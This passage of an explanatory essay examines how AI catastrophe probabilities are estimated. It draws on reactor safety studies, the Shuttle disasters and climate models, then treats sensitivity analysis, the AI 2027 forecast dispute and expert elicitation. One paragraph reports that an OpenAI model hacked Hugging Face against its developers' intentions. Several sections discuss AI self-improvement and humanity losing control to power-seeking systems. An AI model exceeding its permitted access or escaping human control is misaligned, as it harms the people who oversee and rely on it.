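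A very small number from a single argument deserves much less trust. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be sure enough of an argument to support a figure that low. Even if the argument had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant only a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, the probability of disaster would be at least 10⁻¹⁸, far above 10⁻⁴⁰.

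The formula also applies to Ord and colleagues' paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and a reader should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, the 10% chance that they are right raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

### High estimates and middling ones

Doubt about an argument moves an extreme estimate, whether high or low, towards what the reader would otherwise believe. Suppose a careful argument for Yampolskiy's 99.99% had a 10% chance of being flawed, and a reader would otherwise put the risk at 10%. The reader's estimate should then be 91%, which puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe at about 1 in 11 rather than 1 in 10,000.

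The 0.4% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave for transformative AI by 2043 is more fragile. If a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that their framework is badly wrong, and would put the probability at 30% in that case, the estimate rises to 6.3%, nearly sixteen times their figure. Almost all of that 6.3% comes from the reader's own 30%.

Estimates near 10% change less. Even if an argument for 10% has a 50% chance of being flawed, a reader who would otherwise say 2% ends up at 6%, and one who would otherwise say 20% ends up at 15%. Structural doubt is therefore a better objection to the claim that AI is almost certainly safe, or almost certainly fatal, than to an estimate of 10%. But the adjusted estimate then depends partly on what the reader believed before considering the argument.

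### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers have tested a multi-step risk model against decades of experience. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to estimate the risk of a major reactor accident. The commission's leaders hoped to persuade the public that reactors were safe, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the regulatory work, published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

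No US commercial reactor had melted its core, so Rasmussen's team calculated the probability of a meltdown from the probabilities of smaller events. They started each *event tree* with an initial failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and split it at every safety system according to whether that system worked. To estimate the chance that a system failed, they used a *fault tree* to trace the failure back to pumps, valves and human errors, for which they had data. They then multiplied the probabilities along each path of the event tree and added the results for the paths that ended in a melted core.

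As a made-up example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) and the emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts, the probability of both failures together is 1 in 100,000 a year. Multiplying the two gives too low a figure if a single fire can break the pipe and disable the cooling. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is similar to the shared errors that widened the three-step estimate earlier.

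The team estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and said this could be too high or too low by up to a factor of five. They also calculated that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 or more people in a year as a meteor striking a US population centre. They admitted that nobody could prove that their list of accidents was complete, but thought they were unlikely to have missed one that would significantly change the total.

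Fierce criticism of the study led the NRC to appoint a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but were "certain that the error bands are understated". They blamed thin data, poor statistics and weak treatment of common-cause failures, and they were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to the risk as the study team had claimed. Other choices had pushed the figure up, such as giving no credit for operators improvising their way out of trouble, as operators at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had done during a fire.

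Even so, Lewis and colleagues considered the method sound and said the NRC should use it more. In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent Congress a statement on the review, in which the agency withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable (Hendrie 1979). The agency still allowed relative comparisons between accident sequences and between designs.

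Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A fairly small loss of coolant had become a disaster because operators misread what was happening. Rasmussen's team had named small leaks and human error as major contributors to the risk, while most regulators worried about large pipe breaks. *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, an online investigation of whether the case has lessons for AI forecasting, cautions that readers could easily find a lucky hit in a 21-volume report after the fact. But Lewis and colleagues had singled out small leaks and human error six months before the accident, and complained that the NRC was neglecting them.

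The core-melt forecast was too low. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, count three core-melt accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the forecast and just inside the factor-of-five band. The first two accidents came within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the forecast.

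The comparison is a little unfair, because Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design. Leaving out Chernobyl would bring the ratio down to about three. Counting the three melted reactors at Fukushima separately, as *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) allows, would push it up again. Some estimates in the nuclear industry were much further off. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, an industry rebuttal of the Lewis review, concluded that the Rasmussen study's figure was most likely *too high* by a factor of 12.

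Benjamin and colleagues also sorted the accidents by cause and found that only Fukushima came from a kind of risk the study had modelled. At Three Mile Island the control room lacked the instruments to diagnose the problem, which the team had not considered, and at Chernobyl the operators took dangerous actions of a kind that risk models left out at the time. Counting only Fukushima, the rate is one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the forecast of 1 in 20,000. With a single accident the match could be luck, but it suggests that the inputs were reasonable and that the error came mostly from what the model omitted.

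The figure was still a large improvement on what officials had believed. Wellock reports that the Atomic Energy Commission expected Rasmussen to confirm that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event, which was wrong by a factor of at least 200. The manufacturer General Electric had put the chance of a reactor not shutting down when it should at less than 1 in 400 trillion, while the commission's staff put it at 1 in 1,000. Anyone who rejected the study's number as unreliable and went back to the old assumption would have been much further from the truth.

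The study had little effect on decisions at first. Engineers fixed a valve problem that it had exposed, but Lewis and colleagues found that its ranking of causes had barely affected the NRC's research and rules. That changed after the accident. According to the NRC's short online history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, official inquiries called for more risk analysis, and by 1982 the agency's chairman considered it important for licensing, new designs and deciding what to inspect.

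A ranking of causes can be right even when the estimate of total risk is badly wrong. If an analyst underestimates every cause by a factor of five, the order stays the same. Missing causes also matter less for a ranking, because engineers can still fix the worst item on an incomplete list. Neither point applies to the meteor comparison, because it set a doubtful reactor figure beside a risk from a completely different source.

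### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers and engineers differed by a factor of 1,000 in their estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the orbiter Challenger and its crew in January 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100 and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

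Past flights suggested a much higher risk. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and that special care could bring it below 1 in 100. The Shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets on every launch. NASA officials replied that the rockets in that count had carried no crew, and that on a crewed flight the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that it *was* close to 1 or that it *ought* to be.

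NASA also had a mathematical model of the part that failed. Hot gas had been eroding the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and engineers fitted a curve to predict the depth of the erosion. Some data points were twice the fitted value and others were half. Because the erosion on one flight had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that nobody understood the joint, and the factor of three provided no safety margin.

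NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two, Challenger and Columbia, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. With the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* mentions a study by a NASA contractor, done just after Challenger, that put the risk at 1 in 78. That was closer to the actual rate than the engineers' estimate.

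The engineers' figure was probably much too low for the early flights, though. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) recalculated the risk at each stage of the program using NASA's latest risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights. Benjamin and colleagues give Hamlin's result for the first flight as 1 in 12. collectSPACE, a space news site, reported 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which ended in the loss of Challenger.

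These figures also come from a model, and they may overstate the risk. By the figures reported in the press, NASA should have expected two or three losses in the first 25 flights, but it had one. The chance of completing the first 24 safely would have been only about 7%, so either the early crews were lucky or the retrospective estimates are too high.

Even a thorough analysis in 1985 would have missed most of the danger. Benjamin and colleagues removed from Hamlin's model the causes that the two accidents later revealed, leaving roughly what careful engineers could have known just before Challenger. The risk in the full model was about five times as high as in this reduced version. In Ord and colleagues' terms, P(not A) for a Shuttle risk model at that date was 1, because any such model was certain to omit important causes.

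There is less evidence that risk analysis improved Shuttle decisions than that it improved decisions about reactors. The managers' number probably made those decisions worse by making a warning look reassuring. The GAO's *Space Shuttle* recounts that after Challenger, the National Research Council told NASA to rely less on qualitative judgment and more on probabilistic methods. NASA built such models, and one from 1998 put the risk at 1 in 234.

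Around that time NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the external fuel tank. More foam began to break off and strike the orbiter, and by Hamlin's recalculation the total risk rose by about 80%. Foam destroyed Columbia in 2003. Hamlin found that the risk fell substantially only after engineers had learned from each accident what to fix. A model helps with hazards its builders know about, and NASA learned about the largest ones from fatal accidents.

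### Climate damage models

Economists who study climate policy use *integrated assessment models*, which link emissions to warming and warming to economic losses. One purpose is to estimate the social cost of carbon, the monetary damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2017), the economist Robert Pindyck calls the models "close to useless" for policy and says they create an illusion of knowledge and precision.

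Suppose economists agree that 2°C of warming costs 0.5% of world output. If losses grow with the square of the temperature, 6°C costs 4.5%. If they grow with its fourth power, 6°C costs about 40%. Both curves fit the agreed figure, and nobody has observed an economy at 6°C. Putting a range around the 0.5% moves both curves up or down together, but leaves the ninefold gap between them at 6°C.

Pindyck reports two replies from defenders of the models. The first is that policymakers need some kind of model. The second is that modellers can assign probability distributions to the unknown parameters and run the model thousands of times with values drawn from them (Monte Carlo simulation). Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018) quotes him answering that "we don't even know the correct equations". He would rather vary a few key inputs one at a time and show the results,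 because readers can follow that.

The modellers could go further and include both curves, giving each a weight. This is better than picking one, but the weights would largely determine the result, and there are no data to set them. The defence that some model is necessary is stronger, because a regulator who weighs costs against benefits and refuses to put any figure on climate damage is in effect using zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

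Pindyck doesn't propose zero. He argues, in a passage that Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* reprints, that the social cost of carbon depends mainly on how likely a catastrophic outcome is and how bad it would be. By this he means much more warming than expected, or a much larger loss of output from moderate warming. He would ask climate scientists and economists for those numbers directly and keep the analysis simple enough for others to check. (Structured methods for doing this, known as expert elicitation, come later.)

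The proposal still relies on guesswork. An expert who says there is a 5% chance of losing a fifth of world output is also guessing about an economy nobody has observed, and may have a model's output in mind. But readers can see that the expert's figure is a guess, whereas they may mistake a guess inside an equation for a finding. The drawback is less consistency, since people using a model must at least apply the same assumptions about emissions, warming and growth throughout.

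Nobody can say whether the headline numbers were right, because the largest damages lie far in the future and the social cost of carbon can't be observed. Their effect on decisions is also disputed. Pindyck thinks they mislead policymakers, but it's hard to know what policymakers would have used instead. His objection applies mainly to models that produce a social cost of carbon or an "optimal" policy. Other integrated assessment models are used to work out how an energy system could meet a given temperature target, and they depend much less on a damage equation.

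### How far the comparison with AI carries

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with Challenger, argues that AI's lack of objective probabilities is only a difference of degree. The Shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers often have to derive rough probabilities from expert judgment. This is right about risk management in general but understates the engineers' evidence. They had data from 2,900 rocket flights and 24 earlier Shuttle missions, as well as measurements of O-ring damage. Rasmussen's team had failure rates for pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable data on whether people can keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves.

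In this respect, AI estimates are closer to the climate models, where the disputed equation covers conditions nobody has seen. They are arguably less well founded, because climate scientists at least agree on the physics that connects emissions to warming.

It would also be a mistake to adjust AI estimates by the size of these errors. Reactor estimates were too low by a factor of four to ten, and a careful Shuttle analysis would have been too low by a factor of about five. Multiplying Hubinger's 10% by five would give 50%, and multiplying it by ten would give certainty. The engineering figures were low partly because analysts missed causes of failure. An analyst of AI risk can miss causes of failure too, but can equally miss ways in which people would notice trouble and stop it, as Rasmussen's team missed the operators' ability to improvise.

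These cases are also famous because something went wrong. During the Apollo programme, a NASA analysis put the chance of success below 5%. Astronauts then landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts, and all of those crews came home. Flawed models can also greatly overstate risk, and people who study only disasters will miss those cases.

Ranking causes is the most promising method to borrow from the reactor study. A chain of estimates like Carlsmith's could show which step most deserves research, even if its total is unreliable. But Rasmussen's team could rank small leaks above large ones because they had separate evidence on each. Carlsmith's chain mostly lacks such evidence for its steps, so a ranking of them is about as uncertain as the total.

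Feynman's reasoning about the O-rings applies better to AI because it doesn't require a failure rate. When OpenAI's model hacked Hugging Face, it did what its developers had not intended and had tried to prevent. Taking comfort from the limited damage repeats NASA's argument that the O-rings had a safety factor of three because they had eroded only a third of the way to failure. The incident is a good reason to distrust a very low estimate of AI risk.

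## Sensitivity analysis: finding which unknowns matter

The *Reactor Safety Study* proved more useful for ranking the causes of a meltdown than for estimating the total risk. Sensitivity analysis similarly ranks a model's inputs by how much each one affects the result. It can show which inputs are worth improving, and often most of them turn out to matter very little. It can't improve the inputs itself, so it doesn't answer sceptics' objection that no method can fix the inputs behind AI risk estimates.

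### Dividing up the uncertainty

*Sensitivity analysis* measures how much each uncertain input contributes to the uncertainty in a model's output. People often confuse it with uncertainty analysis, which measures only how uncertain the output is. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) recommends doing both, starting with the uncertainty analysis.

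The analyst gives each uncertain input a distribution, which specifies how likely each of its possible values is. A computer draws a value for every input at once, runs the model, records the output, and repeats this thousands of times. Uncertainty analysis measures the spread of the outputs, and sensitivity analysis then divides that spread among the inputs. The spread is usually measured by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean.

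An input's *first-order index* is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the output and X_i is the input. E[Y | X_i] is the average output when X_i is fixed and all the other inputs vary. The index is close to 1 if this average changes a lot as X_i moves across its range, and close to 0 if it barely changes. The index is also the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned only the true value of X_i.

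The *total index* is

T_i = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X_i)] / Var(Y)

The total-order index of an input X_i is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if we learned every input except X_i. It is larger than the first-order index when the effect of X_i depends on the values of other inputs, which statisticians call an interaction.

Suppose an analyst estimates the yearly chance that a laboratory accident starts a pandemic by multiplying three inputs (the numbers here are made up). About 50 laboratories do the relevant work, and the analyst is 90% sure this is right to within a factor of 1.2. Each laboratory accidentally releases a virus about once in 500 years, give or take a factor of 2. About one release in 1,000 starts a pandemic, give or take a factor of 10. The product is 1 in 10,000 a year.

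If the errors are log-normal and independent, as in the first column of the earlier three-step example, their variances add on the log scale. Each input's variance is proportional to the square of the logarithm of its factor.

| Input | Uncertain by a factor of | Logarithm of the factor, squared | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of laboratories | 1.2 | 0.03 | 1% |
| Releases per laboratory | 2 | 0.48 | 8% |
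| Chance that a release starts a pandemic | 10 | 5.30 | 91% |

The product is uncertain by a factor of about 11 in either direction, so its 90% range runs from about 1 in 110,000 to 1 in 900. If researchers counted every laboratory and established the release rate exactly, that factor would fall only to 10. If they instead established just the chance that a release starts a pandemic, it would fall to about 2.

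These shares are for the logarithm of the risk. For the risk itself, the release rate has a first-order index of about 3% but a total index of about 18%. The total index is larger because the release rate matters much more if escaped viruses often spread than if they almost never do. The analyst has to choose a scale, and the choice affects the result. The logarithm suits someone who wants the right order of magnitude, and the ordinary scale suits someone who plans to multiply the risk by the number of deaths.

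### Changing one input at a time

Many modellers use a simpler method. They set every input to its best guess, move one input to the top and bottom of its range, note how much the output changes, and return that input to its best guess before moving the next. This works well if the model is linear, meaning that a given change in an input always changes the output by the same amount. It also works for the logarithm of a product, as in the laboratory example.

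Varying one input at a time fails when inputs interact. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, and either can keep the core cool alone. An analyst who starts with both pumps running and switches off one at a time sees no effect and concludes that neither matters. But if each pump independently has an even chance of failing, each has a first-order index of one third and a total index of two thirds.

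The method also leaves most combinations of inputs untried. With three inputs, the possible combinations form a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so every point tried lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube, which fills about half of it. With ten inputs, the equivalent ball fills only 0.25% of the space. People studying catastrophes have particular reason to test the corners, where several inputs are extreme at once.

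Saltelli and colleagues checked how common the error is by reviewing the 20 most cited papers on sensitivity analysis from 2012 to 2017 in each of 19 fields, which left 280 papers after they removed overlaps and irrelevant ones. In 57, the modellers had varied one input at a time in a clearly nonlinear model. In another 125, the reviewers couldn't tell which method the modellers had used or whether the model was linear. The share of flawed papers is therefore 20% if all the unclear ones were sound, 37% if they are left out, and 65% if being unclear counts as a flaw.

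The word "false" in the title is stronger than this evidence supports, because the reviewers classified methods and didn't rerun the models. Some of the flawed papers may still have identified the right inputs. But these were highly cited papers, and typical ones are probably worse.

Modellers move one input at a time partly because it makes the cause of each change obvious and keeps the model near a baseline they trust. Moving all the inputs together is more likely to crash the model, although a crash can reveal bugs. A less respectable reason is that varying every input across its full plausible range may produce an embarrassingly wide range of results. A client who has paid for a cost-benefit analysis doesn't want to hear that the project might make a large profit or a large loss.

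### Hidden and inflated uncertainty

"Garbage in, garbage out" usually means that bad inputs give bad outputs. In 1990, the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz used it more narrowly, for work "where uncertainties in inputs must be suppressed lest outputs become indeterminate", as Saltelli and colleagues quote them. By this definition, a model with poorly known inputs is acceptable as long as the modeller shows how uncertain they are. It becomes garbage when the modeller narrows the input ranges because honest ranges would make the result indeterminate.

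Widening the inputs and checking what the result still rules out is a fairer test of AI risk estimates than asking whether their inputs are well known. Carlsmith does reasonably well on this test, because he published the full range of 1% to 40%, which is very wide but still rules out a risk of one in a million. Nobody can apply the test to a bare p(doom), because it has no inputs to widen.

Funtowicz and Ravetz also wanted any number used in policy to come with five pieces of information: the numeral, its unit, its spread, an assessment of its quality, and its pedigree, meaning how people arrived at it. For Hubinger's estimate, the numeral is 10 and the unit is a percentage chance within a decade. The spread is "more than", there is no assessment of quality, and the pedigree is one expert's personal judgment.

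Their ideas led to *sensitivity auditing*, which extends sensitivity analysis from a model's inputs to the choices behind it. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, explain its seven rules:

1. Check whether the mathematics is there for show. A large model discourages criticism, so ask whether its size suits its purpose and its evidence.
2. Hunt for assumptions, including those the modellers have forgotten making.
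3. Detect garbage in, garbage out, where somebody has hidden uncertainty or inflated it.
4. Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do.
5. Be transparent. Publish the code and explain it.
6. "Do the right sums, not just the sums right." Ask who might lose from a decision, and whether the model covers what they care about.
7. Carry out thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analyses, using up-to-date methods.

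The third rule applies to both sides of an argument. Lo Piano and colleagues think hiding uncertainty is the more common abuse. Their example is the PISA tests, which compare the skills of 15-year-olds across countries. The organisers report only the standard error of each country's score, although leaving out recent immigrants or pupils with special needs can change a country's rank by more than that error would suggest. But someone who wants to defeat a regulator's assessment can instead widen its uncertainty ranges until it supports no conclusion. An AI company that dislikes an estimate of 10% would have the same incentive.

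The example for the fourth rule is the economist Nicholas Stern, who ran a sensitivity analysis of his estimate of the cost of climate change only after critics had attacked it. That analysis looked weak under the audit's rules.

During the COVID pandemic, 22 researchers made similar demands in a *Nature* manifesto, *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer et al., 2020). They want modellers to vary everything uncertain at the same time, including the mathematical relations between the inputs. When three of them did this for models of how much land farmers will irrigate in future, the estimates varied more than fivefold. By contrast, the modellers who warned that the United Kingdom could see 510,000 COVID deaths varied a single parameter to get their range of 410,000 to 550,000.

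The manifesto also warns against making models too complicated. The US Department of Energy used 286 sub-models with thousands of parameters to assess a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. But the time water would take to seep down to the waste was uncertain by a factor of 1,000. As in the laboratory example, one very uncertain input made precision elsewhere almost worthless.

Saltelli and colleagues don't want modellers to stop producing numbers, but they think experts should sometimes refuse to give one. The US government epidemiologist Anthony Fauci did this when he told a politician that the question had no numerical answer. Hinton has in effect tried to do both on AI risk, by giving a number and calling it a guess.

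### Whether AI research can accelerate itself

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, uses this kind of analysis in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) to study whether AI systems could do enough AI research to keep accelerating their own progress without more chips or human researchers. Such a "software intelligence explosion" wouldn't itself be an existential catastrophe, but it is closely related to Hubinger's main concern, which is systems that improve themselves.

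In the model, an explosion requires progress in both efficiency and capability. Efficiency is the amount of research that AI does with a given amount of computing on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. If only efficiency improves, people's work on the remaining tasks limits the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same amount of computing has to be spread over more and more tasks.

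Each condition is a ratio that has to exceed 1. The efficiency ratio is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. With Tadepalli's best guesses, it is 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, barely above 1. The capability ratio, which depends on staff growth and the other four inputs, is 3.45.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of the six inputs and calculated how much each input contributed to the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. In the table, growth rates are in log points per year, so 0.92 means multiplying by about 2.5 each year. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

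| Input | Best guess | Range | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 45% |
| Growth of research staff | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 11% |
| How quickly long tasks thin out | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
| How easily one research task can substitute for another | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |
| Share of time-horizon growth due to better software | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 1% |
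| Growth of the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | 0% |

Learning the other five inputs together would remove only 24% of the variance, so the total index for efficiency growth is the remaining 76%. The gap between 45% and 76% is due to interactions. For instance, if efficiency grows at 0.92, the efficiency condition holds only if research staff grow more slowly than that.

The table also shows that an input can be poorly known and still hardly matter. The rate at which tasks become rarer as they get longer has nearly as wide a proportional range as efficiency growth, but its index is only 2%. The capability condition holds in 85% of the draws anyway, so the exact rate seldom changes the outcome. If the model is right, researchers who want to know whether an explosion is likely should focus on measuring efficiency.

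Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this figure is only the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. The ranking of inputs is more useful, but it depends on the same ranges.

The range for efficiency growth combines four published estimates. Three are close together, at 0.92, 0.99 and 1.17, but the fourth is 0.09, far below the bottom of the range. If that estimate were right, the efficiency ratio would be about 0.1 and the model would rule out an explosion.

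An input's share of the variance also depends on how wide its range is. For the efficiency condition alone, on the log scale, efficiency growth accounts for about 85% of the variance and staff growth for 15%. If Tadepalli had made the range for efficiency growth half as wide, the split would have been about 58% to 42%.

The analysis covers only the inputs in the model. Tadepalli considers the computing power needed for experiments one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion, but the model leaves it out, so its sensitivity index is zero however much it matters in reality. The model also assumes that AI never takes over research completely, although some forecasters expect it to within a few years.

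### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a much more widely read model alongside *AI 2027*, a story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills everyone. The model forecast when an AI company would first have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding of the company's best engineers, only much faster and more cheaply. It bears on Carlsmith's first step, whether dangerous systems become possible in time.

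*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the computational physicist titotal, objected to both the inputs and the structure of the models. In the simpler of the group's two methods, the length of task that AI can complete starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months. The forecasters gave a little under half the weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on, and infinitely many of them take a total of 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. In this version, AI can therefore complete tasks of any length after 45 months, even if the starting length is a nanosecond instead of 15 minutes.

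The forecast depends heavily on the 10% figure. At 5%, the curve reaches infinity after 90 months, and at 20%, after 22.5 months. But the original simulations fixed it at 10%, so a variance-based sensitivity analysis of them would have given it an index of zero, as it would any input the modeller treated as certain, however important.

A range can also be too narrow to be informative. In their other method, the forecasters fitted a curve to AI scores on a benchmark of research engineering, and had to guess where scores would level off. They guessed 2.0 and reported that using 1.75 or 2.25 instead made little difference. But all three values are above 1.5, which they took to be the best human score. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never match the best human. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied that they had put the ceiling where they thought the highest achievable score was. That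 is reasonable, but the test doesn't show how the forecast would change if they were wrong.

The structural objection is more serious. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the record of AI progress if some data points can plausibly be ignored. Their forecasts for the arrival of a superhuman coder range from less than a year away to never. A modeller could include the choice of curve in a sensitivity analysis by picking one at random for each run and calculating a sensitivity index for that choice. But with only 11 data points, the probability assigned to each curve would mostly reflect the modeller's opinion.

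The AI Futures Project conceded several mistakes and paid titotal $500. Its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the simpler method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The group agreed that many curves fit the data, but said they should have given *more* weight to accelerating growth. They argue that an AI that is better than people at everything can do any task a person can, however long it takes, so its time horizon has to become infinite at some point.

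They also defended publishing a flawed model, arguing that the alternative is intuition and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". This argument has some merit. Because the code was public, critics could find the errors and everyone could see how much they mattered, which wouldn't have been possible with an intuition. But a correction of 27 months is large for a forecast whose original median was 28 months away, and many readers had seen the polished graphs before the correction. titotal's complaint that people were making life decisions based on a shaky model is still reasonable.

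The dispute also helped show which assumption mattered most. The forecasters assumed that AI would speed up AI research well before it could replace human coders. titotal pointed out that dropping this assumption from the group's preferred method made the median about four years later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a new model, released that December, which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, in significant part because the forecasters now expected less of this early speed-up. Removing one assumption and rerunning the model is a crude test, but here it identified one that the forecasters later revised.

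### Ranking Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's estimate is simple enough to analyse by hand. Suppose each of its six probabilities could be off by five percentage points either way. The steps about whether safe systems are much harder to build, and whether power-seeking grows until humanity has lost control, are both put at 40%. On the log scale, each would account for about 31% of the variance in the estimate, because five points is a larger proportional error in a smaller number. The first step, whether the AI systems in question are possible by 2070, would account for only 12%.

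If the estimate for the first step could instead be off by 20 points, it would account for about 70%. Research on when advanced AI will arrive would go from a minor concern to the top priority, only because the assumed error is larger.

One way to choose the ranges is to see how much people disagree. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, does this in an interactive version of Carlsmith's six steps. Open Philanthropy had asked several reviewers for their own values, and the modellers fitted a distribution to the answers for each step. The answers for the first step were spread almost evenly across the scale, while nearly everyone rated the last step almost certain. This makes the wide range for the first step look more realistic.

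But disagreement among reviewers is a poor measure of how uncertain each should be, because reviewers who share a mistaken assumption will agree closely and all be wrong. The interactive model also treats the six inputs as independent, which its makers admit is probably false.

The interactive model also shows how much the result depends on how the steps are framed. Widening the ranges around Carlsmith's own values lowers the median risk from 5% to about 0.75% but hardly changes the mean. Carlsmith's chain requires six things to go wrong. If the modellers had instead assumed that catastrophe happens unless people solve six problems, wider ranges would have raised the median risk. The mean avoids this problem if the inputs are independent, but it can't be used to decide which framing is right. That depends on whether one thinks humanity usually avoids catastrophe even when some things go wrong,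 or only when everything goes well.

Users can also choose how much weight to give Carlsmith's argument relative to broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe. This at least makes the judgment visible. The modellers hope it will help opponents find out where they disagree. A similar model did this in a dispute over old oil platforms off California, where 20 of 22 organisations ended up backing the same plan. That example is encouraging, but engineers and biologists can inspect an oil platform, while the inputs to an estimate of existential risk are harder to check.

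The ranking of unknowns in a sensitivity analysis therefore depends on the ranges and the model's structure, and somebody has to judge both. Tadepalli could base the range for efficiency growth on published measurements, but most of Carlsmith's steps have no measurements, so their ranges have to come from asking experts.

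## Expert elicitation: getting numbers where there are no data

Expert elicitation is a structured way of getting numerical judgments from experts about quantities that nobody can measure before a decision has to be made. The sceptics' third premise is that nothing repairs the inputs behind AI risk estimates. If any method can repair them, it is probably expert elicitation.

### How an elicitation differs from a poll

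An analyst who runs an expert elicitation first defines the quantity so exactly that somebody could later look up the answer. "Serious cyberattacks" is too vague, but the dollar losses from ransomware in one country in one year would do. If a pollster instead asked a thousand AI researchers how likely AI is to cause a disaster and averaged the answers, the respondents would picture different disasters over different periods, answer within seconds, and never find out that a colleague knew something they didn't.

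The analyst then asks for a range before a best guess, because people who name a best guess first tend to stay too close to it. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, and then state how sure they are that the range contains the truth. The analyst stretches every range to the same level of confidence so that the ranges can be compared. Suppose an expert gives a range of 10 to 40 and a best guess of 20, and is 70% sure of the range. To stretch it to 90%, the analyst multiplies each end's distance from the best guess by 90/70, which gives a range of about 7 to 46.

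Experts first look up whatever evidence they can find and answer alone. A facilitator then shows the group all the answers without names, and they discuss why the answers differ. Two people may have read the question differently, or one may know of a study that the others missed. Everyone then answers again in private, and the analyst combines the second set of answers, usually with equal weights. The experts don't have to agree, and none of them can see whether another deferred to a senior colleague.

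IDEA is a modified form of the older Delphi method. In Delphi, the experts never meet. They fill in questionnaires over several rounds, and after each round they see a summary of the others' answers and reasons. This format hides the experts' status more thoroughly than a discussion does, but makes it harder for them to question one another.

Neither procedure checks whether the experts are good at estimating.

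### Cooke's classical model

In the mathematician Roger Cooke's *classical model*, experts also answer test questions to which the analyst knows the answers but they don't. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), which forecast changes in food prices, the facilitator wrote test questions about past changes.

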